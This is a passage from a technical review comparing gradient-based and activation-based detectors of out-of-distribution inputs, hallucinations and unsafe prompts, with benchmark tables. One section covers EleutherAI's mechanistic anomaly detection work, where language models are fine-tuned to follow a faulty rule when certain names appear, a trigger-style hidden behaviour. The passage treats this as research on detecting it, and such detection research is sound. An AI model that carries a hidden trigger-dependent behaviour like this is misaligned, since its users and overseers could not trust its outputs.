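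A parameter gradient can flag an atypical input even when the model gives it high likelihood. One example is a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. The all-zero input has the highest density, but samples from the model almost never come near it because their squared length ‖x‖² is close to 3,072. The derivative of log p(x) with respect to log σ is ‖x‖² − 3,072. It averages zero over samples from the model, with a standard deviation of 78. For the all-zero input it is −3,072, which is 39 standard deviations below the mean.

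The derivative with respect to the means is x, whose length is about 55 for ordinary samples and zero for the all-zero input. This OOD input therefore has a gradient that is far too large for one parameter and far too small for the others, so a detector should look for both unusually large and unusually small gradients.

In this example, the derivative with respect to log σ is −2 times the difference between log p(x) and its average. The typicality test already uses that difference to reject inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high or low, and it needs only a forward pass. A deep network has many more parameters, so its score vector could reveal deviations that the likelihood misses.

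### Combining the gradients of many layers

According to Dauncey and colleagues, the ideal measure of the score vector g is gᵀF⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Their Glow model has about 44 million weights, so storing F would take 7,700 terabytes. They therefore treat the layers separately and replace F within each layer with a constant times the identity matrix.

To justify this, they computed small blocks of F and found that the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. This is weak support, because a matrix with 10,000 rows, ones on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else has the same ratio, but one of its eigenvalues is about 2,000 and the rest are 0.8.

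The resulting detector computes the logarithm of the squared length of each layer's gradient. It fits a normal distribution to each layer's values on ID images held out from training. A new image's score is the sum of its negative log densities under these distributions, which treats the layers as independent. Gradient sizes differ between layers by orders of magnitude, but each layer's distribution has its own mean and variance, so the largest gradients do not dominate the score as they do in a single norm over all parameters.

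Dauncey and colleagues trained one model of each type on each of five image datasets and tested it on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over these 20 pairs. In the rows with five images, the detector makes one decision for each group of five images from the same dataset.

| Model | Images per decision | Typicality test | Layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 72.6 | 85.2 |
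| Glow | 5 | 84.5 | 96.9 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 81.3 | 87.9 |

With single images, layer gradients beat the typicality test on 17 of the 20 pairs for Glow but only 10 for the diffusion models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the example that made the likelihood problem well known, gradients scored 87.5% and typicality 86.0% on Glow, but on the diffusion model gradients scored only 55.7% and typicality 90.1%. Glow has 1,353 layers and the diffusion model 276, and Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the additional layers provide more useful features. The larger gains with groups of five are less relevant to a deployed system, which rarely knows that several inputs come from the same source.

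Some failures were severe. With a Glow model trained on small ImageNet images, layer gradients had an AUROC of 30.0% for detecting photographs of faces, so the faces usually scored as more typical than the ImageNet test images. Detection also depends on the quality of the generative model. With variational autoencoders that produced poor samples, the average AUROC on single images was 54.2% for layer gradients and 50.0% for typicality.

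The typicality test uses only the model's output, so these results do not compare gradients with hidden features. Other forward-only methods can also outperform typicality. Dauncey and colleagues applied a different classifier to the gradient norms of models trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with MNIST as the OOD set. On Glow, it reached 81.9%, compared with 99.8% for an earlier score that combines the likelihood with how well the image compresses. On PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time, the gradient norms reached 97.9% and the earlier score 96.7%.

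### Gradient direction in autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. If we treat the decoder's output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, the squared reconstruction error is the negative log-likelihood of the image given the code, up to constants. The gradient of this error with respect to the decoder's parameters is then a score vector.

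When a model reconstructs its input x as x̂, the input is also the target, which changes the earlier argument about the last layer. For a fully connected last layer with input features h, the gradient of half the squared error is h(x̂ − x)ᵀ. In a classifier, h determines both factors of the last-layer gradient, but here the second factor also depends on x, so two images with the same h can have different last-layer gradients. A forward pass still provides both factors.

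Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, use the direction of the decoder's gradient. Dauncey and colleagues object that the average gradient is close to zero in a well-trained model, so the directions of ID gradients should vary widely. Kwon and colleagues address this by adding a term to the training loss that encourages each layer's gradient to align with the average of earlier training gradients. At test time, low alignment with that average marks an image as an anomaly. The method is not post hoc because it changes the training.

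Each network learned one CIFAR-10 class and had to reject the other nine. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. The latent loss, which only variational autoencoders have, measures how far an image's code is from a standard Gaussian.

| Network | Reconstruction error | Latent loss | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 56.4 | – | – |
| Autoencoder with gradient term | 55.4 | – | 66.1 |
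| Variational autoencoder | 52.6 | 58.3 | – |
| Variational autoencoder with gradient term | 52.8 | 55.0 | 64.7 |

About 60% of the improvement over the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error comes from cars and trucks. The reconstruction error had AUROCs of 35.3% and 39.0% on these classes, so a network trained on cars usually reconstructed other objects better than cars it hadn't seen. Gradient direction largely corrected this failure, which resembles the likelihood problem, and raised the AUROCs to 61.9% and 70.9%. On birds, cats and dogs, the plain reconstruction error was slightly better.

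Neither baseline in the table is a strong activation-based detector. Deep SVDD is a closer comparison. It also changes the training, by pulling the feature vectors of ID images into a small sphere. It averaged 64.8%, while Kwon and colleagues' combination of gradient direction and reconstruction error averaged 66.4%. On MNIST, the combination reached 97.3%, and the best activation-based methods reached 97.5%. The gradient method's main advantage in these comparisons was its small size, since three of the competing models had 27 to 59 times as many parameters.

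### What changes for language models

A language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The label for each prediction is the next token in the text, so no separate labels are needed. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over its T tokens. The last-layer gradient of the negative log-likelihood is the sum of hₜrₜᵀ over all positions, where rₜ is the residual for the token that actually follows.

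Text length affects the gradient norm because training code usually averages the loss over tokens. If the gradients at different positions are unrelated, the norm of their average is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens, so a text of 400 tokens has half the gradient norm of a similar text of 100 tokens. A detector based on the gradient norm would therefore partly measure length.

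Memory is also a constraint. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing a subspace of 200 directions, like the one Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would take 2.8 terabytes.

"In-distribution" is also harder to define for language models, because developers often do not publish their training data, and the data are so broad that few prompts clearly fall outside them. Studies instead use a set of reference examples, such as safe prompts or questions that the model answers correctly. Their detectors target particular kinds of behaviour, so the results are only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

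Few studies compare gradients directly with hidden states. *OpenHalDet* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It sorts detectors that use a model's internal signals into four groups, none of which is based on gradients.

### Predicting wrong answers

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses parameter gradients to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. The method appends a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to the question instead of the model's own answer. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of that reply. Using the same short reply for every question reduces the effect of answer length.

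The method uses the gradient with respect to one weight matrix in each layer, the down-projection, which returns the feed-forward network's output to the main stream of activations. For a set of labelled questions, it averages these gradients separately over correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. It represents a new question by the cosine similarity between the question's gradient and each of these averages in each layer. A small transformer learns to predict the outcome from these similarities.

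The table shows the range of AUROCs, in percent, for separating correct from wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. It covers 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

| Detector | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | parameter gradients | 81–86 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | parameter gradients | 80–85 |
| Semantic entropy | disagreement among ten sampled answers | 74–81 |
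| Confidence | maximum softmax probability | 73–79 |
| Hidden-state probe | activations of the last layer | 69–77 |

Grad Detect beat the hidden-state probe by 9 to 14 points on every model. Kamat and colleagues conclude that gradients contain information that activations alone do not provide. However, the probe uses activations from one layer, while Grad Detect combines gradients from all layers and uses a different classifier. A fairer test would measure how similar each layer's activations are to the average activations for correct and for wrong answers, then feed those similarities to the same small transformer that Grad Detect uses.

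The probe was also a weak baseline. Its AUROC was 2 to 6 points below that of plain confidence on all 11 models, although Kamat and colleagues describe the probe as better than every output-based method.

The paper also states that the last five layers contain over 97% of the useful gradient signal, meaning that a detector using only those layers retains over 97% of its accuracy. The first five layers alone retain 96–97%, so the signal is not concentrated near the output. This is possible because, in backpropagation, the gradients of early layers also depend on the error signal from later ones.

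The gradient method doubles inference time when it uses all layers and increases it by half when it uses only the last five. Semantic entropy takes about ten times as long as a single answer, so the gradient method is relatively fast among the stronger detectors in this comparison.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) focuses on wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. Its detector adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question, measures how much a gradient changes, and treats a large change as a sign of hallucination. This measurement approximates the curvature of the loss without computing a Hessian.

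### Unsafe prompts and anomalous behaviour

Gradient direction can also help recognise unsafe prompts. *GradSafe* (2024) selects "safety-critical" parameters and looks for gradient patterns that unsafe prompts share. It uses only a few example prompts and no further training, and it outperformed models fine-tuned for the task. Hidden states compared with the same few examples might work as well, so the result does not show whether gradients were necessary.

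*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises GradSafe for using cosine similarity, which depends on the signs of the gradient entries. For example, the gradients (3, 2) and (3, −2) involve the same parameters to the same degree, but their cosine similarity is only 0.38. The paper's method ignores the signs, so it measures which parameters a prompt affects but not whether their values would rise or fall.

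The closest comparison of gradient and hidden-state features comes from the research group EleutherAI, but it uses gradients with respect to activations, not weights. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with the first set of names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty behaviour on hard questions with new names.

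The gradient features, called attributions, are computed from the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", so they need no label. They estimate how much this difference would change if the output of an attention head, which carries information between tokens, were replaced by its average. Johnston and colleagues tested activations and attributions with the same two detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

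| Model | Detector | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis | 74.1 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 76.2 | 73.0 |

The differences on Mistral are too small to matter. EleutherAI's earlier *MAD research update* reports that the Mahalanobis distance detector scored 87.1% with activations and 80.5% with attributions on the same model. On Llama, activations did better with both detectors.

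EleutherAI also tested a detector that learns from unlabelled test data as well as the trusted examples. It reached 93.6% with activations, 84.0% with the best attributions, and 68.8% with only the norm of the gradient at each attention head. Reducing these gradients to their norms therefore discarded much of the useful information.

Attributions did much better on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 95.7% with attributions and 51.3% with activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that attribution-based methods were also substantially better on Llama at detecting the faulty rule in questions about sentiment. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

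Activation and attribution features make partly different errors. Across datasets and layers on Mistral, the AUROCs of the two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation-based and an attribution-based detector. In EleutherAI's first report, simple combinations of the two kinds of features did worse than activations alone, which had an AUROC of 87.1%. Joining the two sets of features gave 85.0%, and averaging their scores gave 84.3%.

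## Head-to-head tests of gradients and activations

EleutherAI's experiments ran the same detectors on activations and attributions, so any difference in the results had to come from the signal. Most comparisons on images change both the signal and the scoring formula. Wu and colleagues come closest to separating the two, applying the same six existing scores to a network's ordinary features and outputs and then to its reduced gradients.

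### Six scores with both signals

The six scores are MSP, energy, ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, KNN and BATS, which clips each feature to a range typical of ID data and then computes the energy. Wu and colleagues tested four public ImageNet classifiers (three convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16) on the usual four OOD sets. The table gives average FPR95 in percent, with features first and gradients second.

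| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.76 / 32.38 | 70.47 / 58.38 | 63.15 / 52.81 | 46.10 / 41.03 |
| Energy | 57.47 / 27.90 | 58.87 / 55.05 | 50.41 / 50.56 | 29.17 / 26.88 |
| ReAct | 30.70 / 23.03 | 50.11 / 45.53 | 43.47 / 40.66 | 33.29 / 23.75 |
| BATS | 57.55 / 23.42 | 58.87 / 43.16 | 50.41 / 37.96 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 81.51 / 87.30 | – | – | – |
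| KNN | 56.30 / 43.43 | 86.50 / 65.32 | 88.86 / 70.00 | 60.43 / 56.25 |

Gradients had the lower FPR95 in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were energy on DenseNet-121, which was nearly a tie, and Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, which did badly with both signals.

The ResNet-50 results depend heavily on one OOD set, Places. Using the network's gradients with MSP, energy, ReAct or BATS rejected essentially every Places image, for an FPR95 of 0.00%. The table shows ReAct's FPR95 on each set.

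| OOD set | ReAct with features | ReAct with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 19.49 | 19.87 |
| SUN | 24.07 | 45.34 |
| Textures | 45.74 | 26.90 |
| Places | 33.48 | 0.00 |
| Average of all four | 30.70 | 23.03 |
| Average without Places | 29.77 | 30.70 |

Without Places, features are slightly ahead in FPR95, and the two signals are almost level in AUROC (93.76% for features and 93.93% for gradients).

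The perfect result on Places is poor evidence that gradients signal unfamiliar content. Many Places images are nearly indistinguishable in content from ID images, and on SUN, which contains the same kind of scenes, gradients did much worse than features. A technical difference between the ImageNet and Places files, such as compression or resizing, seems a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two datasets differ greatly in gradient space, and illustrate this with one image from each. The result also didn't carry over to a different ResNet. Seleznova and colleagues ran the method on one with the same selection of Places images, and its FPR95 was 71.04% on Places and 66.35% on SUN.

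The results for the other three networks depend less on Places. The next table compares the best feature-based and gradient-based scores on each network, again in FPR95.

| Network | Features, all sets | Gradients, all sets | Features, without Places | Gradients, without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70 | 23.03 | 29.77 | 30.70 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11 | 43.16 | 46.49 | 39.66 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47 | 37.96 | 40.39 | 38.85 |
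| ViT-B/16 | 29.17 | 23.75 | 23.77 | 19.33 |

Gradients keep a clear lead on MobileNet-v2 and ViT-B/16 and a small one on DenseNet-121.

However, the gradient versions of four of the six scores (MSP, energy, ReAct and BATS) had the advantage of using the newly trained linear classifier, while the feature versions used the network's original last layer. Changing the classifier can by itself change these scores, and training the same kind of new layer on h would have shown by how much.

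KNN needs no extra layer, so it isolates the signal better. With KNN, gradients lowered the average FPR95 on all four networks, but the AUROC results are less clear. On ViT-B/16, gradients gained only 0.43 points. On ResNet-50, they led by 2.33 points with Places included and trailed by 2.70 points without it. They gained about 30 points on MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, but KNN with features was an easy baseline to beat on those networks because its AUROCs, 51.01% and 47.07%, were near chance.

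BATS with features was also a weak baseline. Its results on MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121 are identical to energy's on every OOD set. The clipping evidently had no effect, so the large gains for BATS on these networks are gains over plain energy.

### Smaller images and combined signals

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared KNN on reduced gradients with all six feature-based scores. The gradient method had the lowest average FPR95 on all four networks they tried. It beat the best feature-based score by 11.43 points on MobileNet-v2 but by less than one point on each of the other three.

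They also tested near-OOD images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, gradients had an FPR95 of 41.28%, compared with 43.34% for BATS, the best feature-based score, and 47.96% for KNN on features. With Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 40.45%, 41.97% and 44.23%. The AUROC for gradients was only 0.39 points higher than the best feature-based result on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. The advantage is consistent across both datasets, but it is small and comes from a single network.

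Combining both signals gives stronger evidence that gradients add something. Wu and colleagues added ReAct's score on features to its score on gradients. On ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 19.55%, compared with 30.70% for features alone and 23.03% for gradients alone. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of 11.15 points, which is the improvement over features alone.

The results on Places cannot fully explain the improvement. Even if the combined score made no errors on Places, its average over the other three sets would be 26.07%, still below the 29.77% and 30.70% of the separate signals. On CIFAR-10, adding the two KNN scores gave an FPR95 of 20.24%, compared with 27.59% for features alone and 21.55% for gradients alone. ViM shows that combining two activation-based scores can also help, so a sum of two such scores, for example ReAct and KNN on features, would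 have been a useful control.

Gradients lost their advantage when the network had been trained on OOD examples. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, which trains a model to give uncertain predictions on a separate set of OOD images. Energy and gradients then had nearly the same FPR95 (2.35% and 2.36%), but energy had the higher AUROC (98.55% compared with 97.37%). Outlier exposure acts directly on the outputs, so this test favours output scores such as energy.

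### GradPCA's benchmark

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA and its competitors in six settings, with two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One network in each pair was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and then fine-tuned on the ID set, while the other was trained only on the ID set. The table shows average AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CoRP applies PCA to feature vectors after a nonlinear transformation, and GAIA-Z is the version of GAIA that counts nonzero derivatives.

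| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100 only | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet only | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 94.01 | 86.04 | 82.10 | 90.22 | 88.1 |
| CoRP | 95.38 | 87.65 | 78.77 | 78.65 | 85.1 |
| DICE | 93.20 | 82.80 | 70.58 | 91.72 | 84.6 |
| GradOrth | 92.89 | 85.50 | 66.08 | 90.34 | 83.7 |
| Energy | 85.51 | 84.26 | 67.60 | 83.85 | 80.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 87.85 | 76.55 | 73.55 | 78.03 | 79.0 |
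| KNN | 92.19 | 83.89 | 72.97 | 61.31 | 77.6 |
| GAIA-Z | 63.97 | 88.60 | 68.71 | 72.72 | 73.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.71 | 83.72 | 74.72 | 43.59 | 73.2 |

A different method performs best in each setting. GradPCA leads only on the pretrained ImageNet network, and even there CoRP has a lower FPR95 (56.07% compared with GradPCA's 66.22%). But GradPCA is always close to the best method, so it has the best average, and Seleznova and colleagues therefore present consistency as its main strength.

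The four detectors with the best averages in the table all work with information from the forward pass, so the results do not show that gradients outperform activations. The default GradPCA uses only last-layer gradients, and its score reduces to a calculation on h. GradOrth's score likewise reduces to a calculation on h and p. CoRP and DICE were not presented as gradient methods. The method of Wu and colleagues, which was designed for whole-network gradients, averaged slightly below energy.

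The first version of the GradPCA paper, which Seleznova and colleagues released in May 2025, reported much lower AUROCs for its replication of GradOrth than the later version did.

| Setting | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 63.74 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-100 only | 70.51 | 85.50 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 47.44 | 66.08 |
| ImageNet only | 60.36 | 90.34 |

In the first version of their paper, Seleznova and colleagues reported that GradOrth was worse than guessing on one ImageNet network and poor on the other. In the later version, GradOrth slightly outperforms GradPCA on the second network. The figures for energy, DICE and GradPCA are the same in both versions, so the change must come from how the team ran GradOrth.

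### Pretraining and feature quality

Seleznova and colleagues attribute much of the variation between settings to feature quality, meaning whether the features come from broad pretraining or only from the ID set. They distinguish regularity-based detectors, such as KNN, Mahalanobis and GradPCA, which model the region that ID data occupy, from abnormality-based detectors, such as energy and GAIA, which detect unusual behaviour such as low confidence. They argue that broad pretraining gives features a more regular structure, which helps regularity-based detectors but suppresses the irregularities that abnormality-based detectors rely on.

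On both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, KNN and Mahalanobis did better with pretraining and GAIA-Z did better without it, which fits the account. GradOrth and GradPCA fit less well. Both are regularity-based, but on ImageNet their AUROCs were higher without pretraining, by 24.26 points for GradOrth and 8.12 for GradPCA. GradPCA's rank does follow the predicted pattern, since it came first on the pretrained ImageNet network and third on the other.

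The paired networks also differ in depth or architecture, not only in pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network is a ResNetV2-50 and the other is a ResNet-34. On ImageNet, the pretrained network is a ResNetV2-101 and the other is a ResNetV2-50. Seleznova and colleagues chose pairs with similar ID accuracy, but this does not rule out an effect of depth or architecture. Their advice to prefer regularity-based detectors on pretrained networks is reasonable for KNN and Mahalanobis, but the evidence for gradient detectors is mixed.

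### GradNorm's later record

Huang and colleagues reported average AUROCs for GradNorm of 93.12% on CIFAR-10 and 81.72% on CIFAR-100. Other groups' results have varied widely. In Lee and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, GradNorm's AUROC was 97.99% on one network and 37.76% on another.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of the OpenOOD benchmark. They ran 20 post hoc detectors on the same networks and reported near- and far-OOD results separately. For ImageNet, the near-OOD data are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21k categories) and NINCO (5,879 manually selected images). The far-OOD data are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROCs in percent, near-OOD first.

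| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |

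GradNorm beat MSP only on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1k, where it ranked sixth of the 19 detectors with results. This partly confirms the success that Huang and colleagues reported, since two of their four OOD sets, iNaturalist and Textures, are also part of this far-OOD data. On near-OOD data for the same network, GradNorm ranked 13th, three points behind MSP. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it ranked 19th of 20.

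The choice of OOD sets cannot explain the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results. Both tests include SVHN, Textures and Places365, on which Huang and colleagues' figures for GradNorm average 90.87%. The fourth far-OOD set in OpenOOD is MNIST. Even if GradNorm had scored zero on MNIST, its average of 57.55% across the four sets would mean an average of only 76.7% on the three shared sets.

The networks are the more likely cause, since Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20 and Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with a different training schedule. MSP did well on the ResNet-18, so that network's output probabilities clearly distinguished ID from OOD images. The feature norm, GradNorm's other factor, was probably misleading enough to cancel most of this information. It was also misleading, to a lesser degree, in Igoe and colleagues' tests on small datasets.

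The two ImageNet benchmarks support this reading. They use the same OOD images, but ImageNet-200 has a fifth of the classes and uses a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. On far-OOD data, GradNorm was 5.02 points ahead of MSP on ImageNet-1k and 5.87 points behind on ImageNet-200. Its success therefore depends on the network or the number of classes, not only on the kind of shift.

OpenOOD also changed which datasets it counts as near-OOD and far-OOD between versions. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists GradNorm's AUROC on the first version's ImageNet benchmark as 95.8% on far-OOD data and 75.7% on near-OOD data. The far-OOD sets were Textures and MNIST, whose handwritten digits almost any detector should be able to tell from photographs. The near-OOD sets included ImageNet-O, on which GradNorm scored 48.2%, and two sets that version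 1.5 counts as far-OOD, iNaturalist (93.9%) and OpenImage-O (85.2%). For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues assign datasets to the two groups by how well detectors perform on them, because the 1,000 classes are too varied for a division by content.

### Running costs

A backward pass through a whole network takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a whole-network gradient score should need about three times as much computation as MSP. In practice, it can be far slower than that suggests. On four consumer graphics cards, Wu and colleagues needed 687 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-18 and 748 for a ResNet-50. At the ResNet-50 rate, scoring the 45,000 ID test images in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1k benchmark would take more than nine hours.

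Nearly all of this time goes to the backward pass. On ResNet-50, projecting the gradient took 0.32 milliseconds and the new linear layer took 0.70. ResNet-50 took only 9% longer on an ImageNet photograph than ResNet-18 took on a CIFAR image, although it does several times as much arithmetic. Most of the time is therefore probably overhead from handling one image at a time, which better code could reduce. Seleznova and colleagues compute gradients in batches, and GradPCA processes more than 100 ImageNet images per second, although it differentiates only the last layer.

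The table compares preparation and storage for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The storage figures assume four bytes per number.

| Detector | Work per image | Preparation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | forward pass | none | none |
| GradNorm | forward pass, if computed from h and p | none | none |
| KNN | forward pass and a search | features of the training images | about 10 GB for the full training set |
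| GradPCA, last layer | forward pass and last-layer gradient | class means | up to 8 GB |
| Wu and colleagues | forward and full backward pass | 45 minutes for class means, plus training a linear layer | about 100 GB |

Activation-based detectors can also need a lot of storage, as KNN does, though using only a sample of the training images would reduce it. GradPCA could use much less memory than the table lists. Its default score needs only the mean feature vector of each class, and storing those vectors instead of gradients would take about 8 MB.

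Storage is harder to avoid in Wu and colleagues' method, because each of the 1,000 directions has as many entries as the network has weights. They suggest splitting the directions between several graphics cards. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate PCA subspace needs 200 directions instead of 10. Preparing it takes 14 hours for a ResNet-18, compared with about 20 seconds for class means.

Whole-network gradients must perform much better to justify this extra computation, since some methods that began with derivatives, such as FOLD from Park, Jung and colleagues, no longer need a backward pass.

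### Why the rankings disagree

Some baselines are weaker than they should be. On the CIFAR-100 network without pretraining, Seleznova and colleagues report an AUROC of 20.95% for ReAct and 84.26% for energy. With a high enough ceiling on activations, ReAct clips nothing and equals energy. A result 63 points lower must come from an unsuitable ceiling or an error in the code, so it is weak evidence about ReAct as a method.

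The same results probably contain a labelling error. Without pretraining, ODIN and the largest logit have the same six AUROCs, one per OOD set, but in a different order. The two detectors agree on each set when the network is pretrained, so one of the rows without pretraining probably has its columns in the wrong order. This does not affect the averages, but it makes the figures for individual sets less trustworthy.

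Tuning is another source of bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, chose settings using the test data. OpenOOD provides separate OOD images for tuning, such as 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet that do not appear in the test set. GradNorm has no settings to tune, so it does not benefit from these images as ReAct and KNN do. Wu and colleagues clip their ImageNet gradients at the 70th percentile, and they study how this choice affects accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark itself.

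The ID test images differ between studies too. For the GradPCA benchmark, Seleznova and colleagues use ImageNetV2, a later set of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues classify ImageNetV2 as covariate-shifted because its makers selected the images somewhat differently. A detector that responds to this shift would reject more ID images in the GradPCA benchmark than in Wu and colleagues' test. GradPCA's CIFAR tests also include the resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD excludes because they have obvious artefacts.

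Methods also tend to do best in papers by their own authors. Wu and colleagues' gradient method averaged 95.45% AUROC on ImageNet in their own test, but 78.03% in Seleznova and colleagues' test on another ResNet. GradNorm's results on CIFAR-10 fell even further. The later tests used different networks, so the drops need not be due to bias. A team unfamiliar with a method may also run it badly, as happened with GradOrth. Such a mistake is less likely for GradNorm in OpenOOD, because Yixuan Li co-wrote both the GradNorm and OpenOOD papers.

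Many of the gaps between detectors are small compared with the variation from retraining the same network. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network three times, and the standard deviation of the near-OOD AUROC was 0.20 points for KNN, 0.46 for energy and 0.98 for GradNorm. On far-OOD data, GradNorm's standard deviation was 3.22 points. The scores of two detectors on the same network partly rise and fall together, so the gap between them may vary less than either score. Still, Wu and colleagues' near-OOD leads of 0.26 and 0.39 points in AUROC come from one trained network, and retraining could plausibly reverse them.
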